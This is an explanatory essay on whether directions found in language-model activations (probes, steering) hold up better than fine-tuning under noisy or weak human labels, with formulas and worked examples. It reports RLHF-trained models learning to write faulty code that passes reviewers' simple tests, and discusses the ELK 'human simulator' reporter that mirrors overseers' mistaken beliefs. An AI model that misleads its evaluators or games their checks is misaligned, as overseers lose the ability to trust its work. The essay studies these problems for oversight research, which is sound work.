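# Can finding directions in a model's representations make up for poor labels when oversight is weak?

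## Weak oversight, label errors and directions in a model's activations

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, shape their models with labels, which are judgements, mostly from people, about which outputs are good. For example, a reviewer reads a program written by a model and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". The developer then uses thousands of these labels either to build a filter for new programs or to train the model to write safer ones. Some of the labels are wrong. A reviewer might miss a flaw that only shows up in another file, or reject sound code because it looks odd.

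Two kinds of method can learn from these labels. Gradient fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit the labels. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and look for a direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that varies with a concept (here, whether code is safe). Because a direction is simple, it might be less affected by reviewers' mistakes than fine-tuning is, and it might even replace good labels where nobody can supply them.

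### Why supervision weakens

Good labels for code are already hard to get. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) point out that telling secure code from subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, especially when AI-written software looks unlike the programs people have found flaws in before. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers complete coding tasks with an AI assistant, and only two caught critical vulnerabilities. One of the two, who had about a year and a half of experience, spotted an authorisation flaw that more senior participants missed. Nobody had asked these developers to audit the code, so a dedicated reviewer would presumably do better.

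The volume of model output makes oversight harder. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI write that autonomous coding systems quickly produce more than people can check thoroughly. People may also lack the skill to judge the output. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is dangerous to run. A label from a supervisor less capable than the model is a weak label, and more labels become weak as models improve.

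One response is to help the supervisor, which researchers call scalable oversight. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges the arguments. OpenAI already uses a form of scalable oversight in its automated code reviewer. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that the company's cloud coding system writes by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a further change. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. There is little experimental evidence for scalable oversight so far. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage for two simple protocols in which people checked answers from GPT-4. *Automated alignment is harder than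 you think* (2026) points to a problem in principle. Most protocols split a hard question into easier ones, and some of those still require judgements on which experts disagree.

Weak-to-strong training uses imperfect labels without correcting them and tries to produce a model that is more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The large model could have learned to copy the small one's mistakes, since the training rewards doing so. The researchers hoped that a strong model might already represent the right answer, so that the labels would only need to elicit it. In their experiments, the large models consistently outperformed their supervisors but fell well short of the same models trained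 on correct labels. The researchers also note a weakness in the analogy to human supervision. A future model will probably represent human judgements very clearly, which may make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's were.

### Random errors, systematic errors and missing labels

How much harm a wrong label does depends on what caused the error. Suppose reviewers click the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of which program they are reviewing. These label errors are random and occur at the same rate in both classes. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists this as symmetric or uniform noise.

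Random errors can also strike the two classes at unequal rates. Say the review form starts out set to "safe", and reviewers whose shift ends before they finish leave it there. Unsafe programs now collect wrong labels and safe ones do not, but chance still decides which unsafe programs. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes such cases with two numbers: $\eta_+$, the share of truly positive examples that receive a negative label, and $\eta_-$, the share of truly negative examples that receive a positive one. Either may exceed one half, provided that

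$$\eta_+ + \eta_- < 1.$$

With "safe" as the positive class, reviewers mark as safe a share $1-\eta_+$ of the safe programs and a share $\eta_-$ of the unsafe ones. If $\eta_+ + \eta_- = 1$, these shares are equal and a "safe" mark gives no information about whether a program is safe, which is why the condition is needed.

Systematic errors depend on what is in the example. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) produced such errors unintentionally in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave student programmers ten minutes to judge each program a model had written, and checked the verdicts against a full set of tests. Then they trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is fine-tuning that rewards outputs people are likely to approve. After training, the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, while the programs became barely more correct.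 The students tended to write a couple of simple tests per program, and the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed them. The wrong labels were therefore concentrated on programs of this kind, and a second student who tested the same way would probably have made the same mistakes.

That last point gives a practical way to tell the kinds apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error that annotator $i$ makes on item $j$ at occasion $t$ into three parts,

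$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\beta_j$ stands for the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's lasting tendencies and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for passing circumstances such as fatigue. In one of their illustrations, two annotators both misjudge an ambiguous claim that coffee cures depression, and do so again at the second attempt. In another, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D which a better-informed colleague accepts. Asking the same person again helps only with fatigue. Asking other people helps with individual tendencies as well, if those people differ. Neither does much about an item that misleads nearly everyone.

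Papers define "noisy not at random" differently. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses it for any error that depends on the example's features, while Diochnos reserves it for errors that an adversary chooses and calls the rest "noisy at random". A plainer distinction is whether errors depend on the content of an example beyond its true class. Errors in weak labels mostly do. Burns and colleagues say this of their own small models, whose errors they consider much harder to deal with than uniform noise, because a weak supervisor makes mistakes where a task exceeds its ability.

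Sometimes there is no label at all. A team with a million lines of new code and six reviewers will leave most of the code unread, and if the reviewers skip what they cannot follow, the unlabelled code will also be the hardest. The team could train on easy programs whose labels are known to be correct (trusted labels) and hope that the result carries over to the hard ones (easy-to-hard generalisation). Or it could use a method that needs no labels, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

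### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector, written $h$ below. Each layer adds to this vector and passes it on. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with roughly eight billion weights, $h$ has 4,096 entries. One can picture it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space where similar inputs lie close together.

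The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term's current popularity to work from 2022. In the version set out in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), an activation vector is a constant plus a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions, and the weight on a direction measures how strongly its concept is present. One concept may need several directions, and code security seems to be an example. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) compared how activations in five models change when ten kinds of cryptographic mistake are repaired. They used the cosine between changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosines were 0.61 to 0.69 for repairs of the same mistake in different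 programming languages, but only about 0.1 for repairs of different mistakes in the same language. Treating "safe code" as a single direction is therefore an approximation, but their steering results show that it is usable.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Run the labelled programs through the model, record $h$ for each at a chosen layer, average each class, and subtract:

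$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{negative}).$$

In two dimensions, if the safe programs average $(4, 1)$ and the unsafe ones $(1, 3)$, then $v = (3, -2)$. The probe classifies a new program by comparing the dot product $v \cdot h$ with a threshold, such as its value at the midpoint between the two averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this kind of probe for true and false statements under the name mass-mean probing.

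A logistic probe arrives at its direction by fitting the labels. It estimates the probability that a program is safe as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ labelled programs,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tilde y_i \log p_i + (1-\tilde y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is 1 if the reviewer marked program $i$ "safe", whether or not that was correct, and 0 otherwise. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) uses both kinds of probe on the same activations, and they generally give different directions. Despite its simple form, the logistic probe can usually fit every label, including the wrong ones, when there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions. The difference of means can't be adjusted to fit each label in this way, because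 it only averages activations.

Steering uses a direction to alter behaviour. While the model runs, it replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average unsafe activation $(1, 3)$ exactly onto the average safe one, $(4, 1)$. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, note that $\alpha = 1$ typically brings out a behaviour and $\alpha = -1$ suppresses it.

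Gradient fine-tuning can use the very same loss $L$. The difference lies in what may move. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, so that the activation is really $h_\theta(x)$, a function of the weights and the input $x$. A probe holds $\theta$ fixed. Fine-tuning repeats the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \nabla_\theta L,$$

which nudges every weight a little (by an amount that $\lambda$ controls) in the direction that lowers the loss, and so reshapes the activations themselves. A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small adapter matrices beside them; Mallen and Belrose fine-tune this way. For Llama-3.1-8B the sizes compare as follows, taking as the adapter example one rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in each of the 32 layers.

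| Method | Numbers that the labels determine | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 4,096, by averaging | Nothing |
| Logistic probe | 4,097, by fitting | Nothing |
| Steering | 4,096, plus a choice of $\alpha$ | Its activations change while it runs |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | About 2.1 million | Its weights change in effect |
| Full fine-tuning | About 8 billion | Its weights change |

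### Reading a model and changing it

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model's output doesn't reflect. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, extracted a code-security direction by the difference of means and found that the activations often represent a flaw while the model is writing the flawed code. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that linear probes separate secure from vulnerable code far better than prompting the same models does. Such a probe could take over some of a reviewer's work, but it doesn't change the model, which would keep writing the same insecure code until somebody acted on the probe's output.

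Lu and colleagues steered five models by adding one direction to each model's activations, leaving the weights fixed. This raised the share of programs that used cryptography securely by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. They used very clean data, with 48,000 pairs of programs in which the two programs differed only in one secure or insecure choice. The results therefore don't show how well steering works with poor labels.

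"Substitute" therefore has two meanings. A probe substitutes for a reviewer's verdict and is judged by how often it is right about new programs. Steering substitutes for fine-tuning as a way to change behaviour and is judged by what the model then writes, including whether the code still works. Wendlinger and colleagues check whether it works because pushing activations along one direction may disturb other concepts. Fine-tuning can be used either to classify or to change behaviour. Burns and colleagues mostly use it to build classifiers, which should be compared with probes, while fine-tuning a model to write safer code should be compared with steering.

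### Measuring success

For weak supervision the usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

Suppose the weak supervisor classifies 70% of programs correctly, a strong model trained on its labels classifies 82% correctly, and the same strong model trained on correct labels classifies 90% correctly. The PGR is $(82-70)/(90-70) = 0.6$. A value of 0 means that the strong model trained on weak labels does no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it does worse. The PGR is unstable when the supervisor is almost as accurate as the strong model trained on correct labels. If their accuracies were 70% and 72%, a one-point change in the accuracy of the model trained on weak labels would change the PGR by 0.5.

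Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three safe programs have probe scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsafe ones have 0.5 and 0.2, the safe program scores higher in five of the six safe–unsafe pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore $5/6$, or about 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many programs if its threshold is in the wrong place. Doubling the length of $v$ also leaves the AUROC unchanged, although in steering it doubles the change to the activations. Accuracy and AUROC both need a test set with trusted labels, because a probe that had learned all the reviewers' systematic mistakes would score very well if tested against the reviewers' own labels.

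## Three views of what a direction can replace

Labels might teach a model a concept it lacks, or they might only pick out a concept it already represents. Picking out a concept should take fewer and cruder labels, and the three arguments below all rest on the premise that labels mostly do this for a strong model. The arguments differ on which concept flawed labels pick out and on whether fitting only a direction helps. Collin Burns is the first author of a leading paper for two of them, so they don't belong to rival camps.

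### Labels only need to point to the concept

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model that learns to imitate people's writing also learns their misconceptions, and that one that learns to please raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. They think making the model larger probably won't help, because the fault lies in the training objective, so they propose looking inside the model instead. For example, an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying, may learn to lie undetectably while its activations still represent whether it is lying.

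*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to many other concepts, such as honesty and harmlessness, and to steering. The resulting case for directions, the pointing argument, is as follows.

1. A strong model already represents the concept, because the concept is useful for the tasks it learned in training.
2. The representation is roughly linear, so that one direction separates positive from negative examples.
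3. That direction is easy to pick out. A few labels, or a logical property of the concept, are enough to identify it.
4. A method that fits one direction has too few adjustable numbers to memorise many separate mistakes.
5. Therefore poor labels can be enough, and sometimes no labels at all.

For truth, the logical property is consistency under negation, which CCS uses. Burns, Ye and colleagues expect few other features of a model to have this property. Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 example texts are typically enough to find a direction. They built truth directions for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat models from three different sets of examples and tested them on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the largest model, the three directions picked the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, while the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 30%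 of the time. This gap somewhat overstates the directions' advantage, since prompting the model to rate how truthful each answer was reached 59%. The similar accuracy across the three sets is better evidence than the gap that the directions all represent the same concept.

Zou and colleagues also see an advantage in using unlabelled examples, which keeps annotators' bias out of the direction. They consider this important for concepts that a model represents better than people do. They still used some labels, including 25 labelled examples to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true". But a team that needs only a few dozen labels can check each one.

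Burns, Ye and colleagues state the first two premises as conditions. A probe trained on correct labels would have to work, which requires that the model can evaluate the truth of an input and does so while processing it. They say it is unclear when this holds. A model might be able to find a flaw in a program but not check for it while processing the program, and then no direction would reveal the flaw. The second premise would be refuted if a probe trained on trusted labels failed where fine-tuning on the same labels succeeded.

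The argument depends most on the third premise, because a model could contain the information and poor labels could still fail to identify it. A counterexample would be a model that has a direction for truth and a second direction that fits the available data just as well. According to the critics, the second direction represents what people believe.

### A direction inherits the flaws of its data

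The most detailed version of this objection is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which was written at the Alignment Research Center before CCS. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an imaginary AI security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with equipment too complicated for its owners to operate. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage people would approve of.

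Some plans lead to good footage because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must represent the tampering. The owners want to use that information to find out whether the diamond is still there. They train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, on simple cases where people can see what happened.

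Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A **direct translator** finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. When asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they answer as follows.

| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
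|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same loss, so the data don't determine which one the owners will get. If the data include the third case with the person's label, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the person's mistake. Christiano and colleagues conclude that in some sense the labels need "zero systematic error". Random errors are less of a problem, because a simulator of human judgement can't predict a misclick any better than a direct translator can.

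Similarly, in code review, a probe trained on the verdicts of the student programmers in the RLHF study could learn either whether a program is correct or whether it would pass a couple of simple tests. These properties differ mainly on the kind of program the students tended to mislabel.

Christiano and colleagues consider several repairs and look for a counterexample to each. The person who planned the tampering could supply the label, which would then be right even where an onlooker is fooled, but a reporter that simulates a more careful onlooker would still fit it. Training could penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while translation becomes longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Training could also penalise answers that are inconsistent across inputs, but a simulator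 might learn to give consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could satisfy this by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would find compatible with the footage. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and they left that option open.

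"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. Its counterexamples therefore show that a reporter could turn out to be a human simulator, but they don't estimate how often this would happen. Burns, Ye and colleagues say the problem is an empirical one and that current models allow progress on it.

A linear probe is a reporter with only about four thousand numbers, too few to contain a model of human reasoning, so it can act as a human simulator only if the model's activations already represent what people would believe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, think they probably do, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. They also doubt that the features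 that behave like truth are few enough for researchers to list them all and choose the right one. In one of their experiments, methods that use no labels recovered a fictional character's opinion of a film review instead of the review's own sentiment, although Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

Put together, this is the inheritance argument.

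1. A strong model represents what people would believe as well as what is true.
2. Labels from people record what those people believe.
3. Where people are right, belief and truth agree, so the labels can't tell the two directions apart. Where people are wrong, the labels fit belief better.
4. Therefore a direction found from these labels may track belief, and it will then fail on the examples that people get wrong.

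Dropping the labels in favour of logical consistency isn't an obvious way out, because a person's beliefs are largely consistent too.

A small calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a safe program and $-1$ for an unsafe one, and let $b$ be $+1$ if reviewers believe the program is safe and $-1$ if they don't. Suppose the activations have just two entries,

$$h = (t,\ s\,b),$$

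where $s$ is the salience of belief relative to truth, that is, how strongly it shows in the activations. The reviewers see equal numbers of safe and unsafe programs, misjudge a share $e$ of each, and label by what they believe. The difference of means is then

$$v = \big(2(1-2e),\ 2s\big).$$

An unsafe program that looks safe has $h = (-1, s)$, so its score is

$$v \cdot h = 2s^2 - 2(1-2e).$$

The threshold is zero, and a positive score means that the probe classifies the program as safe, as the reviewers would. When belief and truth are equally salient ($s=1$) and the labels are perfect, the score is zero and the probe favors neither answer. An error rate of 5% raises the score to $0.2$, and the probe repeats the reviewers' mistake. If belief is half as salient as truth ($s=0.5$), the score at the same error rate is $-1.3$ and the probe is right. If belief is more salient than truth, the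 probe is wrong even with perfect labels. A logistic probe is more sensitive to label errors in this example. Because belief fits every label, a single wrong label is enough to make the probe rely on belief alone if it is trained for long enough without a penalty on large weights.

So the objection depends mainly on a fairly strong version of its first premise, that the model represents people's beliefs about as prominently as the truth. One could test this by training probes on people's labels and then trying them on questions that people confidently get wrong. If the probes consistently gave the true answer, the objection would still be logically possible but would have little practical force. The TruthfulQA result is slight evidence that they would, since a direction that tracked popular misconceptions would have scored badly. But well-informed people know the answers to those questions,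 so a direction that tracked their beliefs would have scored well.

Labelled methods need accurate human labels even when the model surpasses its labellers. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two problems is harder, so they don't conclude that labelled methods are better.

### Pretraining supplies the tolerance

On the remaining view, a strong model already represents the concept, but tolerance of bad labels is not specific to directions. In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues used fine-tuning to elicit what the strong model already represented. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) also fine-tune models to elicit mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, but they use labels that the models generate themselves. The pretraining argument has these steps.

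1. Pretraining, the initial training on a very large amount of text, gives the model the concept.
2. Fine-tuning starts from that model, so it takes little change to fit labels that match an existing concept.
3. Mistakes that match no existing concept are harder to fit, and short training leaves many of them unlearned.
4. Therefore fine-tuning can tolerate wrong labels about as well as a probe can, even though it adjusts millions or billions of numbers.

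*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for the second step. Language models can express so many functions that fitting labels exactly leads to overfitting, so training needs a way to favour some sets of labels over others. The paper uses the pretrained model to favour labels that are jointly likely, which are the ones with a short description. Scattered mistakes would presumably make the description longer, but a misconception that many people share might not, because the model was trained on a lot of text by people who hold it.

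Burns and colleagues found that larger models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although larger models have more capacity to fit them. This is some evidence against the view that tolerance for label errors comes from having few adjustable values. They also found that models began to overfit to the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data, and they note that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor. The tolerance therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

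Wen, Ankner and colleagues checked whether pretrained models ignore some label error. They compared model-generated labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors, using both as worked examples in a prompt. The model's own labels gave substantially better results, so the random errors did some harm. They suspect that the generated labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. This supports the idea that it matters how well labels match the model's existing concepts, but the comparison involved neither a probe nor fine-tuning.

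The concept also has to be salient. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked for the better of two poems but secretly preferred those that mentioned the sun, their unlabelled method did no better than guessing. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, says that people must still supply something like a task description. They would also have to check that the model interprets the description as they meant it.

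The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that mistakes are harder to learn than the concept. This is plausible when a small model makes the mistakes, since they may not correspond to anything in a larger model. Burns and colleagues concede that human errors may be easier to copy, so the human-simulator problem applies to fine-tuning as much as to probes. One could test the claim that fine-tuning tolerates errors as well as a probe does by training a probe and fine-tuning the same model on the same flawed labels, then counting how many of the labellers' mistakes each repeats on new examples. If the fine-tuned model repeated clearly more of them, the claim would be false, and fitting only a direction would offer some protection that pretraining doesn't.

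### The questions in dispute

The three arguments lead to different expectations on six questions.

1. **Is the wanted concept roughly linear in the activations, including for examples that supervisors can't judge?** The pointing argument requires this. Fine-tuning can manage without it because it reshapes the activations, so a concept that isn't linear would put directions at a disadvantage even with perfect labels.
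2. **Do random label errors harm a direction less than they harm a fine-tuned model?** The pointing argument predicts a clear advantage for directions, because they have so little room to memorise. The pretraining argument predicts a small one at most.
3. **When annotators share a mistake, does the direction follow the truth or their belief?** On the inheritance argument it follows their belief, unless the model represents that belief only faintly.
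4. **When there are no labels, is truth the most prominent feature with the right logical properties?** Burns, Ye and colleagues expect it often to be, while Farquhar and colleagues expect many competitors.
5. **Does a fine-tuned model copy more of a weak supervisor's mistakes than a probe trained on the same labels?** Here the pointing and pretraining arguments contradict each other directly. The inheritance argument predicts that both will copy any mistake that the model can easily represent.
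6. **How many trusted labels does it take to separate a direction for truth from a direction for belief?** A handful might be enough if the two differ clearly, but the labels would have to come from examples that people usually get wrong, where correct labels are hardest to obtain.

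## What random label errors do to a direction

To compute a difference of means, a team sorts programs into "safe" and "unsafe" groups by its reviewers' verdicts, some of which are wrong. If the errors are random, the expected difference still points in the right direction, but the team needs more programs to estimate it accurately.

### A shorter vector that points the same way

Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation of truly safe programs and $\mu_-$ that of truly unsafe ones. Perfect labels and unlimited data would give the direction $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. With imperfect labels, a fraction $a$ of the programs labeled safe are really unsafe, and a fraction $b$ of those labeled unsafe are really safe.

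Random errors strike unsafe programs regardless of their content. The unsafe programs in the safe pile are therefore a fair sample of all unsafe programs, and their activations average $\mu_-$ in expectation. The same holds for the safe programs in the unsafe pile, so the expected averages are

$$\text{safe pile: } (1-a)\,\mu_+ + a\,\mu_-, \qquad \text{unsafe pile: } b\,\mu_+ + (1-b)\,\mu_-.$$

Subtracting them gives

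$$(1-a-b)\,\mu_+ - (1-a-b)\,\mu_- = (1-a-b)\,v.$$

As long as $a + b$ is below 1, the errors shorten the direction vector without turning it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, safe programs average $(4,1)$ and unsafe ones $(1,3)$, so $v = (3,-2)$. If 30% of the labels in each pile are wrong, the piles average $(3.1, 1.6)$ and $(1.9, 2.4)$, and the difference is $(1.2, -0.8)$, or $0.4v$. The same holds in any number of dimensions and however the activations spread around their averages.

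The shares $a$ and $b$ describe piles, while error rates usually describe what reviewers do to each class. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the conversion. If $\pi$ is the share of programs that are truly safe, $\tilde\pi$ the share that reviewers mark safe, and $\eta_+$ and $\eta_-$ the error rates on safe and unsafe programs, then

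$$a = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\eta_-}{\tilde\pi}, \qquad b = \frac{\pi\,\eta_+}{1-\tilde\pi}.$$

If the classes are equally common and both have flip rate $r$, then $a = b = r$ and the factor is $1-2r$. The same flip rate shrinks the direction more when the classes are unequal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are safe and reviewers flip 10% of the labels in each class. The programs labeled unsafe then include 90 unsafe and 90 safe ones, so half of those labels are wrong, and the direction shrinks to about 0.49 of its true length, compared with 0.8 for equal classes.

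### The cost in data

The length of a probe's direction doesn't affect its classifications, so shrinkage would be harmless with unlimited data. With a finite sample, the average of each labeled group also contains sampling noise, and random label flips shorten the true part of the direction without reducing that noise.

Suppose the activations have $d$ dimensions and vary around their class average with variance 1 in each. The average of $n$ programs then has variance $1/n$ per dimension, and the difference between two such averages has variance $2/n$. Over all dimensions the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{2d/n}$. If $D$ is the length of $v$, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

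$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{(1-2r)\,D}{\sqrt{(1-2r)^2D^2 + 2d/n}}.$$

The angle depends on $r$ and $n$ only through the product $(1-2r)^2 n$, so keeping the same angle takes $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as much data as with clean labels. The figures below are for 4,096 dimensions and a true separation of 10.

| Labels | Programs per class | Length along $v$ | Length of noise | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
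| All correct | 500 | 10 | 4.05 | 0.93 |
| 30% flipped | 500 | 4 | 4.05 | 0.70 |
| 30% flipped | 3,125 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.93 |

The formula assumes the noise is exactly perpendicular to $v$ and of typical length, which is nearly true in thousands of dimensions. It also ignores some random variation in which labels flip. At 30% flips and 500 programs per class, that variation typically moves the cosine by about 0.03. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

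How much harm a cosine of 0.70 does depends on how the direction is used. It hardly matters for a probe in this example, because the classes are so far apart that the share of misclassified programs rises from about two in a million to about two in ten thousand. If the true separation were only 2, a perfect direction would classify 84% of programs correctly. A direction found from 500 correctly labelled programs per class would classify 67% correctly, and flipping 30% of those labels would reduce that to 58%.

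Random label errors make steering worse even when the classes are far apart. At a cosine of 0.70, about half of the steering vector's squared length is noise, compared with 14% when the labels are clean. The vector is also too short, and scaling it up by a factor of 2.5 to restore the intended push scales up the noise as well.

El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, find the same pattern for a linear classifier that minimises squared error with a penalty on large weights, when the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. Random flips shrink the average score of each class but don't change the part of the spread that comes from having few examples per dimension. A standard correction uses the known error rates to reweight the loss. This restores the average score but widens the spread, so the correction is no longer the best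 choice in high dimensions, and knowing the error rates doesn't make up for the lost data.

Random label errors have a similar effect on classifiers that don't use a direction, such as the $k$-nearest-neighbour method, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ most similar labelled examples. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) shows that random flips at rate $r$ multiply the variance part of this method's excess error by $1/(1-2r)^2$, the same factor as above. An advantage for directions would therefore have to come from something other than how they handle random flips.

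### Unequal error rates move the threshold

A probe also needs a threshold, and random errors can shift it even when the direction is perfect. The midpoint between the averages of the two piles is

$$\frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}\,v,$$

which is the true midpoint only if $a = b$. Recall the review form that starts out set to "safe". Suppose half of all programs are unsafe and reviewers leave 40% of those at the default, while every safe program gets the right label. Then $a$ is about 0.29 and $b$ is 0, and the threshold moves towards the unsafe average by 14% of the distance between the classes. With a true separation of 2 and unlimited data, the probe passes 24% of unsafe programs instead of 16%.

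Equal flip rates have a similar effect when one class is rarer, because a larger share of the examples labelled as that class are wrong. Cannings and colleagues prove this for linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for the spread of the data. Its boundary stays parallel to the best one at any flip rate below one half, but is almost always shifted away from it unless the classes are equally common. In one of their examples, 90% of the data belong to one class, 30% of labels are flipped, and the best possible error rate is 7.0%. By their formula, the error rate of the classifier trained on noisy labels levels off at about 8.6% however much data it gets, and it misses about 84% of the rare class, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

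The ranking of examples survives better. As Menon and colleagues prove, the AUROC measured against the noisy labels is

$$(1-a-b)\cdot\text{AUROC} + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

A probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 would score 0.66 if 30% of the examples under each label were mislabeled, but a better probe would still score higher than a worse one. A team can therefore use noisy AUROC to choose a layer or a direction. The team generally needs some trusted labels, or some knowledge of the error rates, to set the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

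### The loss function behind the difference of means

The difference of means looks like a shortcut, but it is also what a classifier learns when it minimises a particular loss. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, study this loss as a remedy for random flips. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let $s = w \cdot h$ be the score. The popular hinge loss is $1 - ys$ while that number is positive and zero afterwards. Removing the floor at zero gives what they call the unhinged loss,

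$$\ell(y, s) = 1 - ys,$$

which keeps falling as a correct score grows. If a label flips with probability $r$, the expected loss is

$$(1-r)(1-ys) + r(1+ys) = (1-2r)(1-ys) + 2r.$$

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Whatever classifier minimises one also minimises the other.

With a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights, the minimiser is $w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,h]$, the average activation after reversing the sign of every negative example, scaled by $1/\lambda$. It points in the same direction as the difference between the class means if the classes are equally common, or if the team first subtracts the overall average from every activation.

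Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling and adding constants, only one convex loss is robust in their strongest sense, and it is a straight-line function of the score. A convex loss is a bowl-shaped or straight function of the score, which makes it easy to minimise. A loss is robust in the strongest sense if random label flips never change which of two classifiers has the lower expected loss, whatever the data. The losses for the two labels must then add up to a constant, so each is a constant minus the other. If both are convex, both are also concave, so they must be straight lines.

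### How a few flips can ruin a logistic probe

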